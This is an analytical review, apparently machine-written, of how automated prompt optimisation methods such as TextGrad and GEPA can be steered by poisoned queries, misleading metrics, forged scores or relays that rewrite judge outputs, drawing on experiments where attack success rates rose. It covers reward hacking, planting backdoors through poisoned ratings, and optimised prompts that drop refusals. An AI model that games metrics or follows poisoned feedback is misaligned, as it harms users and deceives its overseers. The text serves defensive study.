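# Robustness of automatically optimised prompts to manipulation of the optimisation objective

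## How automated prompt optimisation works and where it can be influenced

Automated prompt optimisation uses software to write and revise the instructions that steer a large language model. The software usually revises the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation, before any user message. A system prompt may be a single line ("You are a helpful assistant") or several pages on tone, format, a company's products and which requests to refuse.

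Developers long wrote prompts by trial and error, and small changes in wording can strongly affect a model's performance. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested several opening phrases on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 71.8% of them with "Let's think step by step." and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." Such a difference is hard to predict from the wording, so it makes sense to have a program test many wordings and measure the results.

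Automated prompt optimisation changes a model's prompt but not its weights, the numbers set during training. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, note that people can read knowledge stored in the prompt but not knowledge stored in the weights. A readable prompt can still have unpredictable effects. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal while a long addition may change little, and that a misleading line in a shared prompt affects a whole class of future answers. Anyone who can manipulate the process that writes the prompt can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

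### One round of the loop

Automated prompt optimisation needs a target model, which answers queries under the prompt, and an optimiser model, which rewrites the prompt. These can be the same model. It also needs a metric, which is a rule or another model that scores each answer.

A round starts with the current prompt and a batch of queries. The target model answers each query, and the metric scores each answer. For arithmetic, the metric can compare the final figure with a reference answer. For open-ended questions, it is often a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The software then sends the prompt, answers and scores to the optimiser model in one message, with an instruction to write a better prompt. The target model answers queries again using the new prompt. The software keeps the new prompt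 if the average score has risen and discards it otherwise. It repeats this process until the budget runs out or the user stops it.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, write the goal down exactly. A task is a pair (x, m), where x is the query and m is whatever the evaluator needs for grading: a correct answer, a marking scheme, a set of software tests. The metric μ takes an answer and m and returns a number between 0 and 1. With the weights fixed, and in slightly simplified notation, the loop looks for the prompt

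$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim T}\left[\mu(\Phi(x;p),\,m)\right]$$

where Φ(x; p) is the system's answer to x under prompt p, and T is the distribution from which the tasks come. Safety does not appear anywhere in this formula. It counts only so far as μ scores it, and only on the queries that T contains. A survey by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, lists safety among the criteria that some newer methods optimise, but finds that most approaches still put performance on the task first.

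### The main methods

The methods differ mostly in what the optimiser model gets to read, and in how the software decides which prompts survive.

Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE, is one of the two early designs. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, showed a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asked what instruction could have produced them. The software scores the resulting candidates (50 by default) on small samples, discards the weak ones, and uses more queries to test the rest. Zhou and colleagues also searched for instructions that would raise the share of true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some of the winning instructions made the model give answers such as "No comment", which score well for truthfulness but tell the user almost nothing. The truthfulness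 metric ignored how informative an answer was, so the search could select these instructions without any attacker's involvement.

OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, adds a memory. At each step the optimiser model reads the 20 best prompts so far with their accuracies, plus three sample problems, and writes eight new prompts. On the arithmetic problems it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", with which PaLM 2-L scored 80.2%. (Yang and colleagues call the target model the "scorer".) Apart from the sample problems, the optimiser model has only the accuracy figures to judge prompts by, and it cannot check whether they are right.

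*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) improves prompts using written criticism instead of a numerical score. The idea comes from neural network training, where a "gradient" gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. One call to a language model criticises the answer, another works out what the criticism implies for the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt. In the experiments, the stronger GPT-4o criticised and rewrote prompts for the cheaper GPT-3.5. Each of twelve rounds used three problems, and a new prompt was kept only if it did better on a separate validation set. Accuracy on an object-counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

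*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) describes Trace, a tool that also gives the optimiser model a record of each intermediate step that led to the output. Trace accepts nearly anything as feedback on that output, including a score, a hint in plain English or an error message, and its default instruction to the optimiser is "Follow the feedback". This design makes the tool very general, but the instruction gives the optimiser model no reason to doubt a comment, wherever the comment came from.

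Two further methods are part of DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls. MIPROv2 is based on MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. It first runs the program on training queries and saves the runs that score above a threshold as worked examples for the prompt. A language model then drafts candidate instructions using a summary of the data and the program. A statistical search tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches, learns which choices tend to score well, and occasionally checks the best combinations on the full training set. MIPROv2 therefore uses the metric both to select the examples and to rank the combinations. If the metric wrongly passes an answer, that answer can end up in the prompt as an example to imitate.

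The other is SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent). According to DSPy's documentation, it samples small batches, 32 queries by default, and picks out the examples on which the outputs vary most. DeepEval's *SIMBA* page, which describes an adaptation of the method, explains that a query on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails reveals more about the prompt than one with the same result every time. The optimiser model compares a good run with a bad one, and the software then either revises the instructions or inserts a successful run as an example. SIMBA has no default metric, so every developer who uses it must supply one.

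### GEPA in more detail

In GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), many separate decisions about which prompts to keep or drop depend on the metric. Agrawal and colleagues start with a simple seed prompt and two sets of tasks, one for learning and one for validation. The software keeps a pool of prompts, which at first holds only the seed. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The software picks one prompt from the pool and runs it on a minibatch from the learning set, three tasks in the published experiments.
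2. A feedback function returns a score for each answer and, where it can, a text: which items of the marking scheme the answer failed, which documents it missed, what error the compiler reported.
3. The optimiser model reads the prompt, the answers and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
4. The new prompt faces the same three tasks. Unless its average beats that of its parent, the software drops it.
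5. A prompt that passes runs on the whole validation set and joins the pool, with its score on every validation task on record.

GEPA's most unusual feature is how it picks the parent in step 1. A search that always builds on the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck on it, so GEPA lists every prompt that holds the top score on at least one validation task. It then removes any prompt if another scores at least as well on every validation task and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto frontier, and GEPA draws the next parent from them at random, with better odds for prompts that lead on more tasks. With the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average over four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the prompt with the best average. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

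A prompt needs the top score on only one validation task to remain a possible parent, but it needs the best average to be chosen as the final prompt. It seems that one corrupted validation task could therefore keep a bad prompt in the pool for many rounds without making it the final choice. This is inferred from how the algorithm works, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test it.

The text in step 2 matters as much as the score. GEPA's standing instructions to the optimiser model include "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and a request to put that information in the new prompt. Much of the method's strength comes from turning lessons from a handful of failures into general rules in this way. But anything else in the answers or the feedback can enter the new prompt in the same way.

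Agrawal and colleagues also inverted the reward, so that prompts scored higher when the target model solved fewer problems, while requiring each prompt to state the task correctly. The search produced an instruction padded with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to copy out the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. The experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, but it shows that a small change to the method can make it produce prompts that worsen a model's performance.

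### Proxy reward and true reward

All these methods raise a score, and the owner of a system wants something that the score only stands for. Wahi writes R(x, y) for the reward that the owner intends for answer y to query x, and R̂(x, y) for the reward that the loop uses. For a prompt p, averaging over the queries and over the answers that p produces gives

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(p) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)]$$

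J is the true reward and Ĵ is the proxy reward. The clearest sign of a problem is a step at which Ĵ rises while J falls. Errors in Ĵ are harmful when they favour some kinds of answer over others, because the search then drifts towards the favoured kind. A uniform error is harmless, since a metric that adds 0.1 to every answer's score still ranks all prompts correctly.

Reward hacking usually means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Biddulph and Carroll, who induced it in GEPA with deliberately flawed rewards, count only behaviour that lowers the true reward. The wider definition is more useful in practice, because a prompt that raises only the judge's score still wastes effort and hides the lack of progress.

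Nobody can observe J directly, and Wahi calls it an idealisation. Researchers have to substitute a second measurement, such as independent tests or expert review, which will have its own errors. When an experiment reports that true reward fell, it helps to know which measurement it used.

### Where the loop can be influenced

The formula and the procedure around it contain six places where a person can change the outcome without access to the weights.

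| Point of influence | What it changes | Who normally controls it | Who else may reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Which situations the loop covers | The developer, who writes them or takes them from customer traffic | Any customer, and so any attacker who signs up as one |
| Reference answers | What counts as correct | The developer or hired annotators | A careless or hostile annotator, or the supplier of a data set |
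| Metric | Which answers score high | The developer, or an outside scoring service | Whoever breaks into that service |
| Comments | The reasons that the optimiser model reads | Whoever runs the metric, or human reviewers | Anyone who can pass off other text as a comment |
| Optimiser model | Which rewrites come up at all | The company that trained it, and the developer who picks and instructs it | Rarely anyone else |
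| Selection rule | Which rewrites survive | The developer, often through a library's default setting | Rarely anyone else |

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways an attacker can influence optimisation into a query channel and a feedback channel. The attacker controls part of the queries and, in some scenarios, the scores, but cannot change the weights or the optimiser's code. Both kinds of control are plausible. A company that tunes its prompt on customer traffic may, for privacy reasons, look only at overall results, not individual requests. A company that buys its scores from an outside service receives only numbers, without explanations that a reviewer could check for anything odd.

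The query and feedback channels are not fully separate, because queries, answers, scores and comments all reach the optimiser model as text in the same message. A customer can therefore try to supply feedback through a query by including text that resembles a score.

The developer, however, controls most of what the table lists, and can make mistakes without an attacker being involved. DSPy's guidance advises people who dislike the results of their first runs to reconsider the metric, among other things. This is sound advice, but it also suggests that the first metric is often a guess. The same guidance says that 30 examples can bring substantial value, though it recommends at least 300. With 30 examples, each one is more than 3% of the data, so a single wrong reference answer or hostile query carries far more weight than it would in ordinary model training.

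### An invented example with ten queries

A made-up example shows how the metric and the queries work together. Suppose a batch holds ten queries, eight harmless and two harmful. Prompt P1 makes the target model refuse harmful requests, while prompt P2 makes it answer everything. Both prompts produce equally good answers to the harmless queries, and each answer scores 0.9.

One candidate metric measures completeness. It gives 0.9 to any full answer, including one to a harmful request, and 0.2 to a refusal. P1, with eight full answers and two refusals, averages (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.76, and P2, with ten full answers, averages 0.90. Another metric gives some weight to harm and scores a refusal 0.7 and a harmful answer 0.1.

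| Metric | Score for a refusal | Score for a harmful answer | Average of P1 | Average of P2 | Prompt that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.90 | P2 |
| Harm-sensitive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.74 | P1 |

Both rows use the same queries, prompts and answers, but the winning prompt differs. If the owner's true reward is 0.9 for a good answer to a harmless query, 0.9 for refusing a harmful one and 0 for fulfilling it, then J is 0.90 for P1 and 0.72 for P2. Moving from P1 to P2 raises Ĵ under the completeness metric from 0.76 to 0.90 but lowers J by 0.18, which is the pattern Wahi describes. These numbers are invented, but Zhao and colleagues found that replacing one measure of usefulness with another was enough to turn a slight fall in harmful answers into a clear rise.

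Now take the two harmful queries away. Both prompts average 0.90 under either metric, and the loop has no grounds for preferring one to the other. In general, if h is the share of harmful queries, a the score for a harmful answer and r the score for a refusal, P2 leads P1 by

$$h\,(a - r)$$

The metric determines a − r, which sets the direction in which the loop moves. Whether this difference shows up in the averages depends on h, which the inputs determine.

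Real optimisers use small batches, which can miss the difference between P1 and P2. If GEPA drew three of these ten queries at random for its first test, it would have about a 47% chance (56 in 120) of drawing only harmless ones. P2 would then tie with its parent, P1, and the software would drop it, even though P2 would have won clearly on the full set. Under the completeness metric, such a draw only delays the bad outcome, since the optimiser model can propose something like P2 again in a later round. If both prompts reach a validation set that contains both harmful queries, P2 matches P1 on eight queries and beats it on the two harmful ones, so P1 leaves the Pareto frontier and cannot become a parent again.

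The example assumes that both prompts score the same on harmless queries, which real prompts never do. Suppose that P1 scored 0.92 on them instead of 0.90. The completeness metric would then select P2 only if more than one query in 36 were harmful. Below that share it would select P1, the cautious prompt, and the developer could not tell from the scores what would happen if more harmful queries arrived.

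## Harmful queries scored by three different measures of usefulness

If every training query is harmful, h equals 1, and the sign of a − r alone decides whether a permissive prompt outscores a cautious one. Zhao and colleagues ran three such experiments with the same query pool, models and starting prompt, changing only the metric. They released the paper in October 2025 and published a revised version in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The results of these three experiments are identical in both versions. In the revision, they added a run with a newer model, GPT-5.1, and said that they ran each experiment only once.

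### Set-up and measures

The attacker in these experiments can submit harmful queries but cannot change the scores. The queries came from HarmBench, a public collection of many kinds of harmful requests, which Zhao and colleagues split at random into 100 for training and 300 for testing. GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) was both the target model and the optimiser model. TextGrad rewrote the prompt over 50 steps of 10 queries each, so each training query was used about five times. The starting prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." To make the results easier to repeat, the experiments used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word.

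The outcome is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of the 300 held-out requests that the target model fulfils. A classifier built on Llama 2, together with some hand-written rules, labelled each answer harmful or harmless. All harmful answers count equally, so a rise in ASR does not show how dangerous the additional answers are.

Zhao and colleagues summarise each run by the highest ASR at any step, minus the ASR before optimisation:

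$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max(\mathrm{ASR}_1, \dots, \mathrm{ASR}_T) - \mathrm{ASR}_0$$

Here T is the number of steps. They chose the maximum because there is no standard number of steps, and a developer might stop at any of them, including the worst. A second measure is the share of steps at which ASR is higher than at the step before:

$$\%\mathrm{ASR}{+} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{I}\left[\mathrm{ASR}_t > \mathrm{ASR}_{t-1}\right]$$

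The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not.

### Results

The default metric was the helpfulness score from the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B. The second run used a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, and the third used QRM's correctness score.

| Metric | ASR at start | Highest ASR | ΔASR | Share of steps with rising ASR | Score at start | Mean score |
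|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (QRM) | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Safe RLHF reward | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −1.67 | 3.68 |
| Correctness (QRM) | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

(The last ΔASR is 0.18 and not 0.19 because of rounding.)

With the helpfulness score, even the worst prompt of the run was safer than the starting prompt. The target model fulfilled about 15 of the 300 requests, down from about 21. With the correctness score, the worst prompt led the model to fulfil about 81, more than three times the starting figure, though it still left nearly three quarters of the requests unfulfilled.

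The optimiser raised the mean score above the starting score in all three runs. The sizes of the gains are not comparable because the Safe RLHF reward uses a different scale.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the helpfulness score, which they say mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so an optimiser that raises it also makes the prompt safer. They consider the other two scores stricter measures of usefulness that give the optimiser no reason to keep refusals. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the results of the runs. One can check it against how each scorer was built.

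### Helpfulness and correctness come from the same model

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes QRM, which uses an existing, frozen reward model to turn a query and its answer into a long list of numerical features. Separate linear layers then estimate how people would rate the answer on each of several attributes. A further network combines the attributes into one overall score, but the prompt-optimisation experiments bypassed it by using single attributes. According to Dorka's model card, the version in these experiments has five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), none of which is safety.

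The helpfulness and correctness scores are therefore two weighted sums of the same features. If those features separate safe answers from unsafe ones, both scores can reflect that difference. The weights differ only because people rated the two attributes differently, and the ratings did not differ by much. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the NVIDIA data set that the ratings come from. At least three annotators rated each of about 21,000 answers from 0 to 4. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.943, and each rating had a standard deviation of 1.27, so either can be predicted from the other with a typical error of about 0.4 points.

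One of the two scores could reflect safety and the other not, though this would be surprising given how similar they are. More than 95% of the queries in HelpSteer2 come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their chats with ChatGPT, so the correlation mostly describes ordinary conversations. Refusals of harmful requests are probably a small part of the data, and the two ratings could differ on them without much effect on the overall correlation.

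The starting scores are some evidence that they do. GPT-4.1 fulfilled only 7% or 8% of the requests under the starting prompt, so these scores are mostly for refusals and other harmless replies. They averaged 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.51 for correctness, whereas in HelpSteer2 the average is higher for correctness (2.96) than for helpfulness (2.87). Refusals thus seem to lose more on correctness than on helpfulness, perhaps because they contain few facts. This support for the explanation is weak because the gap is small and doesn't show how the two scorers rate a harmful answer.

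However, Wang and colleagues looked for the mix of attributes that best separates good answers from bad ones on a benchmark of reward models, and arrived at weights of 0.8 for correctness, 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.45 for coherence. Safety is one of the benchmark's four main categories. If the correctness score did not reflect safety, it would be unlikely to get the largest weight, although the other three categories could explain that weight. On balance, it is doubtful that the correctness score differs from the helpfulness score in the way Zhao and colleagues suggest.

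### The "unified" reward model

The Safe RLHF scorer's full name is beaver-7b-unified-reward. "Unified" could easily mean that it combines helpfulness and safety into one score, and if it does, the explanation would fail for this run. The model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, does not explain the word. It lists PKU-SafeRLHF as the training data and describes the purpose as making another model "more helpful".

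*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a chat model in three rounds, with a new reward model for helpfulness and a new "cost model" for harm in each round. To compare the resulting chat models by one standard, it then trained another reward model and cost model, which it called "unified" because their data came from all three rounds. The unified reward model learned from helpfulness rankings alone.

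The annotators ranked answers for helpfulness separately from harmlessness, and many of the queries were harmful. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other complies in a complete and well-organised way. The second should rank higher for helpfulness and the first for harmlessness. A reward model trained on such helpfulness rankings learns to score compliant answers to harmful requests above refusals, so a − r is positive.

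The explanation therefore holds for this run, in a stronger form than Zhao and colleagues give. They describe the vulnerable metrics as "orthogonal to safety", meaning that the score is unrelated to harm, but on harmful requests the Safe RLHF reward can be expected to be higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones. The reward is also a noisy measure, and agrees with the annotators' helpfulness rankings on 73.95% of test pairs.

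Dai and colleagues intended the reward model to be only part of the objective. Their method maximises reward while keeping average cost below a limit, which restrains behaviour that the reward alone would encourage. The prompt-optimisation run used only the reward model. A developer could make the same mistake by downloading only that model, since the model card includes no warning that the score ignores harm.

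### Usefulness scores differ widely in how much safety they carry

*RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, shows more directly what a usefulness score measures. It presents a reward model with a query and two answers, one better than the other, and counts how often the better answer scores higher. Random choice gives 50%. The table shows results for ordinary chat and for safety, with the first two rows from Wang and colleagues.

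| Reward model | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B trained on HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3 70B trained on the older HelpSteer | 93.3 | 56.8 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 98.0 | 85.8 |
| RM-Gemma-7B | 96.9 | 52.7 |
| PairRM | 90.2 | 40.1 |
| Safe RLHF reward model, first round | 81.8 | 29.4 |
| Safe RLHF cost model, first round | 61.7 | 81.8 |

The first-round Safe RLHF reward model scored the worse answer higher in about seven of ten safety comparisons. The unified model was trained on the same kind of ranking, so we can reasonably expect a similar result from it.

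The two HelpSteer models in the table share a base model and the same five attributes, none of which is safety. The model trained on the newer data does well on safety, but the one trained on the older data does little better than chance. Wang and colleagues did not expect the good result, and suggest that helpful answers and safe answers may go together in their data. A helpfulness score can therefore reflect safety quite well without anyone having planned it, or hardly reflect it at all. A developer cannot tell which from the word "helpfulness" or from the chat results. For example, RM-Gemma-7B is among the best in the table on chat but close to random on safety.

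This supports the explanation's general idea that some usefulness scores also measure safety and others do not. Before starting the loop, a developer can test a score on a few dozen refusals and harmful answers to the same requests and see which kind scores higher. The same test on QRM's two scores would show whether the correctness result has the cause that Zhao and colleagues propose.

### The optimiser model added safety instructions unasked

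Zhao and colleagues report that in the helpfulness run, after the first batch of harmful queries, the optimiser model rewrote the prompt to put safety first and refuse harmful requests, even though the optimiser's instructions mentioned only helpfulness.

The scores probably did not cause this change, because ten answers, most of them probably refusals, give little evidence about whether a scorer gives higher scores to refusals than to harmful answers. GPT-4.1's own training is a more likely cause, since a model trained to be cautious may well respond to ten harmful requests by writing cautious instructions.

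If so, the helpfulness run has a second possible explanation. The score may have neither favoured nor penalised refusals, and the optimiser model's own caution could have kept the prompt safe. The mean score rose from 0.55 at the start to 0.61, so refusing did not prevent gains, but those gains could have come from politer refusals with more explanation.

The other two runs used the same optimiser model, but its caution did not prevent the rise there. It may have written safety instructions in those runs too and removed them when the scores stayed low, or it may never have written them. A history of the prompts from the correctness run would show which happened. This matters because, in the first case, a developer who stopped after a few steps would have got a safe prompt.

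Either way, the caution is specific to a particular optimiser model, and developers should not count on it. It also depends on the model recognising the danger. A batch containing only openly harmful requests is about the clearest warning possible, and the model would more easily miss a few such requests among many harmless ones.

### Could noise explain the differences?

ASR is an estimate from 300 requests. At a true rate of 7%, its standard error is

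$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{300}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. The rises of 16 and 18 points are more than ten times as large.

This comparison exaggerates the increase in ASR, because ΔASR uses the highest of 50 noisy measurements, which is usually above the true value. If optimisation had no effect and each step gave an independent estimate of a constant 7% ASR, the highest estimate would typically be between 10% and 11%, and ΔASR would be about +3 points. Near 25%, the standard error grows to 2.5 points, and the exaggeration could reach 5 or 6 points if ASR stayed at that level for most of the run. Subtracting 6 points still leaves increases of at least 10 points.

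The real exaggeration is probably smaller. Every step used the same 300 requests, so an unusually easy or hard selection would affect the starting and peak scores similarly. Greedy decoding also removes the randomness of token sampling. As a rough check, the starting prompt's ASR was 7% in one run and 8% in the other two, which suggests that repeating a measurement changes it by about one percentage point.

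The prompt very likely became safer in the helpfulness run. The highest value in the whole run was 5%, whereas pure noise around 7% should have produced a maximum above 10%. The upward bias of the maximum therefore makes this result more convincing than a single fall from 7% to 5%, which could easily be chance.

The share of steps with rising ASR adds almost no information. The values 0.49, 0.55 and 0.59 correspond to roughly 24, 27 and 29 rises in 49 step-to-step changes. Tossing a coin 49 times gives 24.5 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so none of these counts is unusual. The measure also ignores the size of each rise. In a run where an attacker forged scores, the share was only 0.44, lower than in the run that became safer, even though ΔASR was 0.23.

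Variation between whole runs is a more serious problem. Each new prompt builds on the last, so one unusual rewrite at an early step can send a run in another direction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each experiment once, because full runs are expensive, and did not measure this variation. It is therefore unclear whether the 18-point gap in ΔASR between the helpfulness run and the Safe RLHF run could be due to chance. If repeated runs with the same metric had a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap would be 2.5 standard deviations of the difference between two runs, which is hard to attribute to chance. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be only 1.3.

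The Safe RLHF result is easier to trust than the correctness result, because the way that reward model was trained gives a reason to expect it. For the correctness result, either the optimisation loop greatly amplified a small difference between two scores, or the result was partly luck. Three more runs with each of the two QRM scores would help a lot in telling which explanation is right.

Even a precise ΔASR would leave out things that a developer needs to know. It describes the worst prompt of a run, but a developer who kept the prompt with the best score might end up with a safer one. It also tends to grow with the number of steps, because each step is another chance to produce a bad prompt, so runs of different lengths are not comparable. Finally, it covers only harmful requests, so a useless prompt that made the model refuse everything would get an excellent ΔASR.

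### The metric and the inputs

The three runs support the claim that the choice of metric changed the outcome for GPT-4.1 with TextGrad and harmful training queries. The main reservations are that results may vary between runs and that it is unclear why the correctness score behaved as it did. It is also unclear whether other models would respond in the same way. The additional GPT-5.1 run does not help compare usefulness scores, because it used a score that rewards harm.

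The three runs varied the metric and kept the inputs the same, so they cannot support the much broader claim that the metric matters more than the inputs. All the queries were harmful, so there were no harmless ones whose scores could outweigh a − r. Real customer traffic would normally contain a far smaller share of harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that injecting harmful queries is not enough to compromise the system "under the current helpfulness classifier". Their abstract omits this qualification when it reports that systems are far more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to "query poisoning alone". The qualification matters because ASR rose to 24% and 27% in two of the three runs, even though the attacker controlled only the queries. If a developer chose the metric used in either of those runs, harmful queries alone may be enough to compromise the system.

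The attack success rate (ASR) may also rise without harmful queries in the training data. An optimiser model that reads only harmless queries could still learn from a correctness score to demand complete and direct answers to everything, and the target model might then follow that instruction on harmful requests. Separating the effect of the metric from that of the queries would take at least four kinds of run, using a metric that includes safety and one that does not, each with and without harmful queries in the training data. Zhao and colleagues ran the two with harmful queries. If ASR also rose without them under the correctness score, the metric would be the main cause. If it stayed near 8%, the rise would depend on both, and filtering the queries would protect a developer about as well as changing the metric.

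## Scores replaced or forged by an attacker

In the runs with three usefulness scores, the attacker chose the queries but every score was genuine. Zhao and colleagues also tested feedback poisoning, in which the attacker influences the scores that the optimiser model reads. An attacker who controls the metric can replace the scores, while one who doesn't can add text that looks like a score to the queries, in the hope that the optimiser model mistakes it for a real one.

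Feedback poisoning is older than prompt optimisation. Many language models learn from human ratings during training, and attackers can corrupt those ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, in which poisoning about 1% of the feedback doubled a model's toxicity when trigger words appeared. Also in 2024, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned ratings to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model fulfil requests it would otherwise refuse. Such attacks change the model's weights, where the damage is hard to find and remove. A developer can read a poisoned prompt and undo the damage by restoring the old prompt, but until then the poisoned prompt affects every conversation, with or without a trigger.

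### A harm score in place of the helpfulness score

For the replaced-score attack, Zhao and colleagues repeated their helpfulness run, changing only the score. They still instructed the optimiser model to improve helpfulness, but gave it a harm score for each answer, which is higher for more harmful answers. They then tried the same attack with Trace instead of TextGrad, and with GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4.1 as both target and optimiser model.

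| Run with replaced score | ASR at start | Highest ASR | ΔASR | Harm score at start | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad, GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Trace, GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| TextGrad, GPT-5.1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With TextGrad and GPT-4.1, the worst prompt led the target model to fulfil about 162 of the 300 held-out requests, up from about 21. This ASR is twice the highest in the correctness run, which produced the worst result with a genuine score.

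A harm score makes a − r in the earlier formula about as large as it can be, because a fulfilled harmful request scores near 1 and a refusal near 0. When the optimiser model reads a batch of refusals with an occasional full answer, the natural conclusion from these scores is that "helpful" means answering everything.

That lesson is harder to learn when the target model rarely gives a harmful answer. At a starting ASR of 7%, nearly half of all ten-query batches contain no harmful answer (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48), so every score in them is about zero. At a starting ASR of 1%, 90% of batches contain none. This may partly explain why ASR rose less with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 may also have written milder prompts or been less likely to follow dangerous ones, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations because the same model both wrote and followed the prompts.

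### How much of each run was dangerous

The worst prompts seem to have been exceptions, judging by the mean harm scores. In all three runs the harm score and the ASR were equal at the start, so the attacker's metric and the researchers' measurement probably used the same classifier. If so, the mean harm score roughly indicates the average ASR over the run. With Trace the mean was 0.08, the same as the starting score, so at most about eight of the 50 steps could have reached an ASR of 0.53, even if ASR was zero at all the others. For TextGrad the corresponding limit is about 17 steps. These limits assume that scores on the training queries follow ASR on the held-out requests.

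The prompts that Zhao and colleagues print from the TextGrad run also alternated between restricting and allowing refusals on legal and policy grounds. After the first pass through the training queries, the prompt treated the evaluation metric as the only valid reason for a refusal. After the second, it again allowed refusals on legal and policy grounds. After the third, it ruled those grounds out almost entirely, and after the fourth, it restored them for a narrow class of illegal content.

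Trace's flat average is not reassuring, because many developers keep the prompt with the best score rather than picking one at random. Doing so may well avoid the most dangerous prompts when the score is a genuine measure of helpfulness, but it selects them when the score measures harm. The highest ASR is therefore close to what a developer following normal practice would get under this attack, which makes the Trace result serious.

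Because one classifier served both purposes, some of the 162 answers may be harmless text that it mislabelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tests the judges used to measure harmful answers, warns that an attack optimised against a judge's verdicts may find the judge's mistakes instead of producing real harm. The prompts leave little doubt that the target model's instructions became more dangerous, but the 54% figure is less certain.

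The score may also not have been the only thing that changed. The printed prompts mention correctness several times, and once a "correctness metric", although Zhao and colleagues say that the optimiser's instructions named helpfulness. If the instructions in this run named correctness, it differs from the helpfulness run in two ways instead of one.

### Why a bare number is hard to audit

A developer cannot tell from a score of 0.8 whether it was given to a clear explanation of photosynthesis or to a full answer to a dangerous request. The only way to check is to read the answer and score it again, which is the work the metric was meant to do.

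Spot checks help, but they need to be larger than one might expect. If an attacker alters a share q of the scores and the developer re-scores n answers at random, the chance of including at least one altered score is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If an attacker alters 1% of scores, a developer who checks 50 at random has a 39% chance of including an altered one, and a developer who checks 300 has a 95% chance. The developer must then recognise the altered score as wrong, which is difficult if honest scorers also disagree with each other.

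Zhao and colleagues' attack would have been much easier to notice. The average starting score was 0.07, compared with 0.55 for genuine helpfulness, so anyone with a record of earlier scores would have seen a sudden fall. The fall would be even more obvious on ordinary customer traffic, because nearly every harmless answer gets a harm score of about zero. An attacker trying to stay hidden would have to leave most scores unchanged. Zhao and colleagues did not test that, so their result shows how far a prompt can be pushed by completely replacing the metric, but not how far an attacker could push it unnoticed.

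The optimised prompt is also much easier to audit than the scores. A person who read the prompt after the first pass would have found the problem within a minute. Reading the final prompt before deployment takes little effort and would probably have worked better against this attack than any statistical check on the scores.

### Who could replace the scores

A developer who uses a hosted model as a judge depends on every service between them and the model. One such service, a relay, passes requests on to model companies, often at a lower price. The relay has to decrypt each message to forward it, so it can also change the reply. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which a relay changes one field of a reply and leaves the rest looking normal. They list scores among the values a relay could overwrite. They also cite a survey of 428 relays by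 Liu and colleagues, who found nine injecting code into replies.

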